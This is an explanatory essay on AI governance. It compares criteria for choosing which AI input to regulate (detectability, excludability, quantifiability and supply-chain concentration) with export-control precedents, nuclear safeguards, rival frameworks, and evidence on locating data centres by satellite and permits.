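# Criteria for choosing which AI inputs to regulate: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply-chain concentration

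## The inputs to AI and what regulating one means

Developers build modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems from computing power, data and algorithms. A government that wants to influence which systems exist, who builds them and how carefully can regulate the finished systems and their use. It can also regulate one of the inputs, but it must then choose which one. The best-known answer comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power, or "compute", is the best input to regulate because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

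### What goes into a model

Computer scientists have long divided machine learning into computing power, algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan introduced this division to policymakers as the "AI triad" in a 2020 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He summarised it in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

His example was GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They devised an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable values to predict the next word of a text. Then they ran it for days on high-performance computers, adjusting the values to improve its predictions. That took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic steps, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

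"Algorithms" here means the code that determines a model's structure and how it learns. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, a ratio that specialists call algorithmic efficiency. Data ranges from scraped web pages to examples that people are paid to write or grade.

Somebody also has to combine the three inputs, and Sastry and colleagues count this talent as a further, secondary input. Talent can matter more than "secondary" suggests. The researchers who invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did so with a new idea and roughly the same data and compute as had been available before.

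The output is a trained model, which in practice is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy can run it. Like data and algorithms, weights are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and send anywhere. Chips are physical objects, and a factory has to make each one.

### From a chip to a training run

One step of a chip's arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, is called an operation. It is often written FLOP, for "floating-point operation", after the number format that most training has used. An AI chip is a high-end processor made for AI work in data centres, as distinct from the chips in phones, laptops and game consoles. Sastry and colleagues estimate that roughly one in every 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip.

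It is easy to confuse a chip's speed with the amount of work it has done. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older AI chip from the American company Nvidia, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The size of a training run, the long computation that adjusts a model's weights to its data, is the total number of operations, regardless of the chips' speed. A run of 10^25 operations, a figure that appears in European law, would take about 53,000 A100s running at full speed for one week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips, because chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. At 30% of peak speed, which Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, the number more than triples.

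After training, the developer or someone else deploys the model. Running a trained model is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service answers millions of people, and the total exceeds the compute used in training. By 2021, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services had estimated that inference made up 80% to 90% of AI workloads.

An American firm such as Nvidia or Google usually designs an AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC most often fabricates it, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print microscopic patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Other firms then package and test the chip. BlueDot Impact cites an estimate that making one computer chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings.

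The finished chip goes to a data centre, a building full of computers with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Fast networking lets thousands of AI chips there work as a single machine, called a cluster. Some owners, such as Google and Meta, use their clusters for their own models, but most AI developers rent computing over the internet from companies called cloud providers. The largest outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The customer sends instructions over a network and may never learn which building the chips are in. Because of this remote access, a rule about shipping chips can have quite different effects from a rule about using them.

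### Target and trigger

People often use "regulating compute" to mean two kinds of rule without distinguishing them. One kind targets the input itself by tracking, limiting or allocating it. The other uses a measured quantity of the input only as a trigger, to decide whom the rule covers, and imposes duties that concern something else.

Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export or pass on AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* that the rule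 is meant to stop customers from getting round existing chip controls by renting compute in third countries. The rule also formally dropped another possible target, model weights, by removing an export category left over from a January 2025 regulation that the government had never enforced.

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to help determine which general-purpose models face extra obligations. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model is then classified as having systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The article does not limit how many chips a provider may buy or how long it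 may run them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to set the scope of a rule in nearly every field of policy. Heim and Koessler recommend using training-compute thresholds only as a first filter. Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do and a rougher one for the harm it might cause, so they think regulators should use it to select models for closer evaluation and should generally choose safeguards based on the results of that evaluation.

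A single rule can use compute both as the thing it regulates and as the threshold for when it applies. The American rule targets chips, but it applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

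The difference matters because the two kinds of rule fail in different ways. Smuggling chips defeats a rule about who may have them, but doesn't affect a rule that counts training operations. The counting rule fails when a developer miscounts or when a dangerous model falls below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues draw the distinction in a footnote, explaining that their discussion of measuring compute is about hardware. So even if chips are a good target for regulation, training compute may not be a good way to decide when regulation applies.

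### Why act on an input at all

Governments do not regulate the inputs to most technologies. BlueDot Impact notes that they regulate cars largely at the point of use, but also restrict the components of nuclear reactors and chemical agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers certain chemicals and their precursors.

The first reason to regulate advanced AI more like chemicals than like cars is that a model in use is hard to find. Sastry and colleagues point out that one copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, so an authority is unlikely to discover which computers are running it. The weights can also be published by developers or stolen. Those who obtain a stolen copy may be criminals or foreign states, whom legal penalties hardly affect.

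Sastry and colleagues argue that the harm a model does need not be proportional to the scale of its use, so a regulator who watches only the largest or most sensitive deployments could miss serious harms. Someone who obtains the design of a new pathogen from a model can pass it on without using the model again. A developer could also run into serious trouble with a model it uses only internally, because the model may have easier access there to private code and to its own weights.

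Governments have often preferred to act after harm occurs, through fines, taxes and damages, which leave people free to experiment but make them pay for what goes wrong. This works as long as somebody can pay. When a harm is too large for any company to compensate for, the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent and no remedy, and Sastry and colleagues advise keeping compute controls for risks that large.

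All this supports regulating the development of AI, but regulating its inputs requires a further justification. A regulator needs some outward sign that development is under way, and Sastry and colleagues think large quantities of compute are the most practical one. If dangerous models came to need little compute to train, a regulator could watch every large data centre and still miss them, even though the case for regulating development would still hold.

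The opposing view is that governments should, by default, regulate harmful uses and products and leave development alone. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has money at stake as an investor in AI start-ups, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that rules based on the mathematics behind a model make life harder for small developers and don't affect whether a criminal who commits fraud with AI is liable for it. The firm says lawmakers who want to protect consumers should pass consumer protection laws.

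People without that financial interest also have reasons to start with how AI is used. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, note that regulators had applied sector rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* advises policymakers to identify the harm as precisely as they can, along with the actor best placed to prevent it. For a biased hiring tool, that actor is probably the employer or the vendor. The amount of compute behind the tool is irrelevant, since small models can discriminate just as large ones can.

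Supporters of regulating AI's uses and supporters of regulating its inputs have, to a fair extent, different harms in mind. Fraud leaves a victim and possibly a suspect, and ordinary law can deal with both. The case for regulating inputs rests on the claim that some models could contribute to disasters whose damage no suspect could pay for. Anyone who rejects that claim has little reason, at least on safety grounds, to care how easy chips are to track. Rules on use are still needed if the claim is right, and Sastry and colleagues themselves expect regulation of deployment to be part of any regime for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

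The European Union has adopted both approaches in one law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used as safety components of products, partly because the technical standards were late. These rules will now take effect in stages, in December 2027 and August 2028. Regulating use has therefore taken longer to put into practice here, although it is the more familiar approach.

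### What control of an input is for

Sastry and colleagues say that governing compute can strengthen three capacities of government.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. A US executive order of October 2023, since repealed, required companies to report the location and total computing power of their largest clusters. A similar rule could require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent computing power at very large scale.

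Allocation is the ability to change who has the means to build AI systems, and so to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Export controls restrict some buyers' access to compute. Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource provide compute to people, particularly academics, who could not otherwise afford it.

Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule. A cloud provider might cut off a developer that has not submitted a required safety audit. More speculative proposals would build enforcement into the hardware, using chips that cannot link into large clusters without permission.

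Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since withholding chips from a company that has broken the rules is both allocation and enforcement. They disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable, and they warn that the same powers could be used to invade privacy or entrench an authoritarian government.

How much regulators can achieve by regulating an input depends on four properties identified in compute. Detectability is how reliably an outside authority can find out that an actor has or uses the input. Excludability is how reliably the authority can keep a chosen actor from having or using it. Quantifiability is how well people can measure, report and check the input's amount and quality. Supply-chain concentration is how few suppliers control the steps needed to produce the input.

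## How the criteria were drawn up and taken up

Export-control officials were deciding which technologies to regulate long before anyone proposed controlling AI chips. They dealt with "dual-use" goods, such as lasers, machine tools and computers, which have both civilian and military uses. No government can inspect every shipment of such goods, so officials had to decide which ones were worth controlling. The criteria they used were much like the four AI criteria, with a few important differences.

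### The export controllers' list

About forty states, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. They agree on common lists, and each state puts the lists into effect under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) includes a single page on how to choose dual-use items, which the states adopted in 1994 and amended in 2004 and 2005. The first test is importance. An item has to be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Officials then consider four more things:

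- whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the arrangement ("foreign availability");
- whether governments can effectively control its export;
- whether they can write "a clear and objective specification of the item";
- whether another export-control regime already covers it, in which case Wassenaar normally leaves it alone.

Foreign availability serves much the same purpose as supply-chain concentration, but it depends on where suppliers are rather than how many there are. If a buyer can get the same machine from a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a control merely moves the sale. Taiwan does not appear among the participating states on the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, so the criterion, read literally, would treat chips from TSMC as available abroad. But the member states have leverage over firms further up the chain, above all ASML in the Netherlands, whose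 machines TSMC cannot do without. Location can matter more than the number of suppliers, since a regulator is better off with five suppliers in friendly countries than with one in a country that refuses to cooperate.

The ability to control exports corresponds to excludability. It also partly covers detectability, since customs officers can't stop a shipment they don't recognise. A clear and objective specification is closest to quantifiability but narrower, because it only settles which items a rule covers, while quantifiability also includes counting how much of the item somebody has. The criterion about other regimes is administrative and has no AI counterpart.

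Wassenaar also keeps two stricter lists, for "sensitive" and "very sensitive" items, which must be more important to advanced weapons. A note to the "sensitive" list excludes materials and components in general commercial use. The states last amended their lists in December 2025 and still post the same selection criteria.

*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009), an Oxford doctoral thesis, identifies three assumptions behind international export controls. It says governments must be able to know whom to direct the controls against, control the transfer of technology across borders, and define the controlled items. The second and third assumptions reappear in the AI framework as excludability and quantifiability. The first concerns the buyer, so no property of a chip can make it true.

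Evans argues that how officials define a technology depends as much on the social relations around it as on its tangible features. Officials coped adequately with quantum cryptography but had much more trouble with computers and the sensors in infrared cameras. Evans traces how the lists went from rating computers in megabits per second to rating them in millions of theoretical operations per second, and then on to controls on software. So computing hardware, which Sastry and colleagues consider easy to quantify, was one of the hard cases under the older system. Measuring a computer is not difficult, but finding a measure and a cut-off that keep separating worrying machines from ordinary ones is much harder, because ordinary machines keep getting faster.

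Governments later extended their controls to intangible transfers, such as sending technical know-how. At the same time, a rival view that technology should be open to all was gaining ground, and Evans writes that this view calls into question whether technology is excludable. The case for regulating compute can be read as a partial reply, since governments can still regulate the machines if know-how escapes their control.

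### From neglected hardware to a unit of regulation

It is unclear whether the people who wrote about AI took anything directly from Wassenaar. The two fields did have contact. CSET published Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and Sastry and colleagues thank Flynn for comments on their drafts. But the predecessor they credit is Tim Hwang, a researcher affiliated with the MIT Media Lab.

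Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that people who wrote about AI's effects on society mentioned chips only to note that they had become faster. Hwang thought that the design of chips and where companies made them mattered too. In fields such as game-playing, compute could also take the place of data, which left computing power as the limit on progress. AlphaZero, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without records of human games.

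Near the end of the paper, Hwang turned to policy and argued that fewer firms and places produce hardware than produce software and data, that governments can monitor hardware more easily, and that it is harder to keep out of a regulator's reach. These points are early versions of three of the four later criteria, all except quantifiability. Hwang also warned that hardware's advantages for regulators might not last. Researchers were working on ways for machines to learn from fewer examples, which could reduce the need for compute. Anyone worried about access to chips would have a reason to speed up that work, so controls on compute could encourage research that makes the controls obsolete.

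Ben Buchanan, whose "AI triad" is the usual way of dividing up the inputs, came to the subject from the rivalry between the United States and China. Buchanan wrote in the opening of a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article that CSET reproduces that policymakers compared data to oil and treated computing power as "a boring commodity". The full article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, republished by Al Majalla, advised the US government to consider restricting exports of certain processors and of the equipment for making them. China was rich in data, but the United States and its allies led in advanced electronics. The argument relies on supply-chain concentration and is made on behalf of the countries where the suppliers are.

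Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua applied the same facts to competition law in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). They argued that competition authorities had looked hard at data and online platforms but had paid too little attention to compute. They recommended compute as a "unit" of regulation, mainly because the alternatives, data and talent, are awkward to regulate. The amount of data that gives a company a dominant position depends on how unusual, good and recent the data is, and on what the people it describes have consented to. Talent is also hard to compare between companies, and if an authority orders a firm to transfer its talent to a competitor, the employees can resign. Compute comes in discrete and usually bulky pieces, so an authority can count them and order a company to sell some.

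When Belfield and Hua (2023) revised the article for a machine-learning workshop, they called this advantage "effective enforceability", meaning a regulator's ability to detect, remedy and punish breaches. Their example was an order to split a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. A research team or a dataset could not be divided as neatly.

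Belfield and Hua see the concentration of the supply chain as a reason for competition authorities to intervene, since a few dominant firms may overcharge customers or shut out rivals. Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, argue that the same concentration makes compute governable. They mention in a footnote that competition authorities have been looking for ways to increase competition in these markets. If the authorities succeeded, compute would meet the fourth criterion less well.

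The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, without waiting for the theory. Buchanan, who joined the White House in 2021, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, that he was part of a small group convinced that compute was central to AI. For mathematical support, the group could point to "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves as its developers use more compute. Researchers who later founded the AI company Anthropic had published these in 2020. In one meeting, a colleague told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but that the people in the room were dealing with practice. Officials justified the restrictions by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking before they said anything about very powerful AI.

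Sastry and colleagues published their four criteria sixteen months later and cited these export controls as an example of compute governance already in use. The criteria thus explain why such a policy might work and what else governments could do with compute, but they were not the origin of the policy.

### Nineteen authors and four properties

The 2024 paper has nineteen authors. Five listed an affiliation with OpenAI, which buys enormous amounts of compute and would come under many of the rules the paper discusses. Four listed the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford, and most of the others worked at universities, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by anyone's employer. Such a disclaimer is probably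 unavoidable with so many contributors, but it means the four criteria can't be counted as nineteen separate expert opinions.

Excludability comes from economics, where it helps to distinguish private goods from public ones. The paper offers no comparable theory for the list as a whole. It says that several properties make compute governable and chooses to "focus on four". The four are not independent. The paper describes supply-chain concentration as a key factor that enhances the other three. With few manufacturers, it is easier to know where chips go, to refuse a customer and to keep count. Simply adding up the scores therefore counts concentration more than once, to some extent.

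A table in the paper rates each input as high, medium or low on each property, and compute rates high on all four. These ratings are the authors' judgements. The part of the paper that defends them gives some good reasons, but it sets no cut-off between medium and high, assigns no weights and describes no procedure that another team could repeat. This may not matter much for compute, since the contrast between a warehouse full of chips and a file that anyone can copy is obvious without a scoring system. It matters more for the middling ratings, where two sensible readers could easily disagree.

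The criteria will also tend to favour compute, because Sastry and colleagues started from its strengths. They present the criteria as "properties that make compute attractive" and then apply them to data, algorithms and talent. Wassenaar's officials, by contrast, wrote their criteria for a long list of unrelated goods and had no favourite among them. Sastry and colleagues also confine themselves to deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI, which needs far more compute than some older methods. They concede that this tilts their analysis towards the conclusion that compute is important, but defend the choice on the ground that deep learning dominates the field, which was true in 2024 and is still true. These biases don't show that the ranking is wrong, but they mean it needs support from outside the framework, and Sastry and colleagues look for some of it in the history of nuclear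 technology.

### Chips and uranium

An appendix compares AI chips with uranium. Miners dig up ore, and mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake. Enrichment plants then process it into material for power stations or, with more enrichment, for weapons. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may be above or below some dangerous level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and both yield products with peaceful and harmful uses.

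The nuclear comparison is most useful for accounting. Much of nuclear control consists of keeping careful records of who produces material, where it goes, and how people use and dispose of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check these records, with help from remote monitoring and serial numbers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly track chips from the factory to the data centre. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, covers dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making advanced chips have only one, so chips look easier to control in this respect.

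The authors acknowledge that the comparison between AI chips and uranium is imperfect. Uranium is radioactive, so detectors at a port can pick it up and inspectors can match its emissions to its exact composition, but a crate of AI chips emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics. Uranium is also the material that a plant processes, whereas chips do the processing, so a chip is closer to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The equivalent of uranium is then data, which is much harder to account for.

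Enriched uranium also has far fewer uses than a capable model, so an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium learns much more about its owner's intentions than one who finds a large training run.

Timing is also harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors estimate a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A regulator could similarly estimate how long a cluster of known size would take to complete a training run of a given number of operations. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, whereas physics roughly fixes the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Sastry and colleagues themselves expect progress in hardware and software to erode many compute controls.

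The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons concerns model weights. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has often not been enough to get one, because the builder still needs the material and the skill to work with it. Someone who downloads the weights of a finished model can skip the compute-intensive stage. The authors say that a person with moderate expertise in machine learning could do this, and that nuclear proliferation offers no obvious parallel. They conclude that developers need strong security and that governments should act before dangerous weights become widely available. A sceptic could just as reasonably conclude that the nuclear model is the wrong one. ICLE, an American law-and-economics think tank, argues in *You Can't Export Control the Future* that AI policy is becoming more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nonproliferation. On this view, governments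 should worry less about whether adversaries can get compute and more about protecting the systems in use against misuse.

Sastry and colleagues partly accept this. They expect risky capabilities to become achievable on hardware that nobody can govern, so they see compute controls mostly as a way to gain time, and they want society to use the compute it can govern to prepare defences. The nuclear record also shows how hard such controls are to set up. States built the regime over decades, often in response to crises, and North Korea got round it. Sastry and colleagues still count it as a proof of concept because there has been no case of nuclear terrorism. That is partly fair, but the nuclear regime has benefited from a material that people can detect and cannot copy.

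### Rival lists

Others have drawn up their own lists, which differ mostly because they serve different purposes. The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has a governance chapter by Martinet, Grey and Cizem. Its section *Governance Targets* sets three conditions for choosing what to govern. A target should be measurable, so that an authority can track and verify what is happening; controllable, so that there are concrete ways to influence it; and meaningful, in that it bears on the things that shape AI's capabilities and risks.

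The first condition merges detectability with quantifiability, which loses a useful distinction, because an authority may be able to measure a cluster precisely once inside the building without having known that the building existed. The second treats the concentrated supply chain as a reason why chips are controllable. This seems right, since concentration has little value to a regulator except as a means of control. The third adds importance to the list. Sastry and colleagues argue for the importance of compute separately and leave it out of their table, so an input such as electric plugs in data centres could score high on all four properties and still not be worth regulating. Including importance also shows which inputs matter but are difficult to regulate, such as data, which the Atlas describes as highly meaningful but hard to measure and control. In this respect the Atlas is closer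 to Wassenaar, where importance comes first.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives six reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Compute corresponds to a model's performance, and so roughly to its risk. It is essential for training. It is objective and quantifiable, developers can estimate it before training starts, and others can verify it afterwards. Finally, because only very expensive training runs reach the threshold, it can single out potentially dangerous models without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers.

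Excludability and supply-chain concentration are both absent because Pistillo and colleagues want a trigger, and a trigger does not keep chips from anyone. They still call compute an attractive "regulatory target", which shows how easily triggers and targets are confused. The criteria they add concern timing and burden. For example, a rule that requires safety tests before a model's release needs a quantity that the developer can forecast. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this article and the 2024 paper, so the two lists are better understood as answers to different questions than as a disagreement. The shared authorship also makes their overlap weak evidence that either list is right.

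| Consideration | Sastry and colleagues | Wassenaar Arrangement | CeSIA | Pistillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the input | Detectability | Partly, under export control | Measurability | Verifiable after training |
| Denying access | Excludability | Effective control of exports | Controllability | Not listed |
| Measuring it | Quantifiability | Clear and objective specification | Measurability | Quantifiable; can be estimated in advance |
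| Who supplies it | Supply-chain concentration | Foreign availability | Part of controllability | Not listed |
| Importance | Separate argument | First test | Meaningfulness | Essential for training; tracks performance |
| Sparing ordinary users | Separate safeguard | Note to the Sensitive List | Not listed | Narrow targeting |

### Who has taken them up

The 2024 paper's conclusion has spread more widely than its criteria. In July 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published a report on American AI strategy, and Janet Egan, a senior fellow there and one of the paper's nineteen authors, called compute "the most effective U.S. lever to shape the global AI landscape". However, the aim had shifted from making AI safe to preserving an American lead, and Egan added that the country could not rely on restrictions alone.

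International bodies have also taken up the subject. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, devotes a section of *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) to the governance of compute and models, and calls compute "the essential resource". The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) is much closer to what Belfield and Hua had asked for. It treats AI hardware as a chain of connected markets, from chip designers to data centres, and draws on older competition cases such as a cartel in memory chips and Intel's rebates to its customers. This attention shows that officials now consider compute important, but it does not test whether compute is more detectable or excludable than the alternatives.

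The Atlas comes closer to using the framework as a method, since it applies its three conditions to data as well as compute. But it cites Sastry and colleagues for much of the case on compute, and it states no procedure for rating either input. An independent test would have to define "high" and "low" beforehand, use scorers who had no part in writing the criteria, and compare their scores with what happened when governments tried to regulate.

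Buchanan's recollections provide a little evidence of the last kind, though he has an obvious stake in the answer. He considers the general theory correct and says he would have acted faster and more aggressively. He would also have chosen a different technical parameter. The 2022 rules did not use performance density, a measure the government adopted in 2023. Evans had found a similar problem in the older controls on computers.

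Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the best counterargument to the chip controls was that the US government was not capable of enforcing them, though he never heard it at the time. He called the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, "chronically underfunded", but he rejects the argument because he thinks the government could build the capacity if it chose to. Still, the four properties mostly describe the input rather than the regulator. Belfield and Hua had included the regulator's abilities in "effective enforceability", and Wassenaar's officials have to consider whether they can control an export effectively before they list an item. A data centre the size of several football fields is highly detectable, but a regulator still needs paid staff to inspect what is in it.

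## Detectability: can regulators see the input?

Compute is fully detectable only if an outside authority can find the buildings that hold the chips, count the chips and work out what they are doing. Sastry and colleagues give compute a single detectability rating of "high". That is fair for finding large data centres, a little optimistic for counting chips, and hard to defend for identifying the work the chips do, which is often what a safety rule is about.

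The argument for detectability rests on the size of the equipment. A cluster for training frontier models contains tens of thousands of chips and can draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. The owner needs an enormous building, a cooling system, a power connection, many permits and up to several billion dollars, and it is difficult to arrange all of that without anyone noticing.

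### How detection depends on size

Sastry and colleagues use the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced. Nvidia sells H100s in systems of eight, and each system draws 10.2 kilowatts. The cluster therefore needs 2,500 systems, which draw 25.5 megawatts (MW), excluding networking, storage and cooling. By the same calculation, 1,000 chips need 125 systems, which draw about 1.3 MW.

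Both clusters are small compared with the largest sites of 2026. In late November, the research group Epoch AI put Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW of IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. It put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The 20,000-chip cluster would draw about a fortieth as much power as New Carlisle, and the 1,000-chip cluster about one eight-hundredth.

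A small cluster can still perform a lot of computation if it runs for long enough. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The calculation uses Epoch AI's figure of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second for an H100 and assumes that the chip achieves 30% of that in practice.

| Cluster | Power | Time for 10^25 operations |
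|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | 0.04 MW | 17 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.3 MW | 195 days |
| 20,000 H100s | 25.5 MW | 10 days |
| Colossus 2 (equal to 1.1 million H100s) | 946 MW | 4 hours |

So a cluster that draws little more than 1 MW could reach the EU threshold in about six and a half months, and an outside observer probably wouldn't notice the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that detection mostly works down to about 10 MW (equivalent to 10,000 H100s) and gets much worse below that. A 10 MW site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites can use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and their electricity use is less unusual.

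The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But inspectors could hardly visit every site if the threshold were much lower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, a number inspectors could plausibly cover.

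As chips become more efficient, a cluster just large enough to meet a fixed performance threshold needs less power and becomes harder to detect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the performance per watt of leading systems grew by a factor of 1.34 each year, so the power needed for a given performance halves roughly every two and a half years. Over the same period, the power needs of the leading systems still doubled every year because companies bought so many more chips, which made the largest projects easier to detect.

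### What outsiders have found

Pilz and colleagues tested how much of the world's AI compute researchers can find without legal powers, relying mainly on what owners and journalists had published. They ran automated Google searches for each 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025 and used a language model to extract mentions of AI supercomputers from more than 20,000 websites. This produced about 2,500 candidates, for which they looked up further sources. Together with existing lists, the search yielded 501 systems from 2019 onwards, which they estimate make up 10% to 20% of global capacity.

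How much the researchers found depended on whether owners had a reason to disclose it. They found about 43% of Meta's H100s but only 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. They also found less than 4% of the AI chips that Google designs for itself, which Google had little reason to advertise because it did not sell them. They could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a supercomputer. The other models were publicly known, but the researchers couldn't tell where the developers had trained them.

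Disclosure can also end. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, after announcements of new machines had repeatedly led to American sanctions. Pilz and colleagues still found 10% to 20% of Chinese capacity, about the same share as elsewhere. They do not publish how they did it because, after earlier reports cited Chinese websites, somebody redacted the pages or replaced them with malware.

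Epoch AI's newer database relies more on physical evidence. It began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had 96 sites in several countries by late November 2026. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the database covered an estimated 15% of global AI compute in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

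Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually starts with a tip from the news, a company announcement or another database. For example, the team read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and compared them with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Unlike warehouses, data centres have rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Because diesel generators pollute the air, American owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives the number and capacity of the generators.

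Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting and measuring its cooling fans, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the team saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. The estimate can be far off when analysts mistake one kind of cooling for another. For a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, it was an implausible 1,500 MW until the team corrected the cooling type. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably has between about 70 and 140 MW.

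The share of compute that outsiders can detect could be higher or lower than 46%. It could be higher because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so it may know of others or could find them if it tried. It could be lower if owners hid their sites, which most of those in the database weren't doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author also worked on Epoch AI's project, concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres and much better for following construction at a known location.

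Aerial and satellite images are still useful to a regulator because owners' statements can be wrong. The company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although the owner, xAI, had been offered permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

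A government can do better than this on its own territory, where it can require owners to report their clusters, ask utilities for electricity records and send inspectors. For sites abroad, its position is closer to Epoch AI's, though it also has intelligence agencies and better satellites.

### Counting the chips

Satellites cannot observe the chips inside a building. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI's results weaken their point about power, at least for power capacity, but their point about chips is still largely correct.

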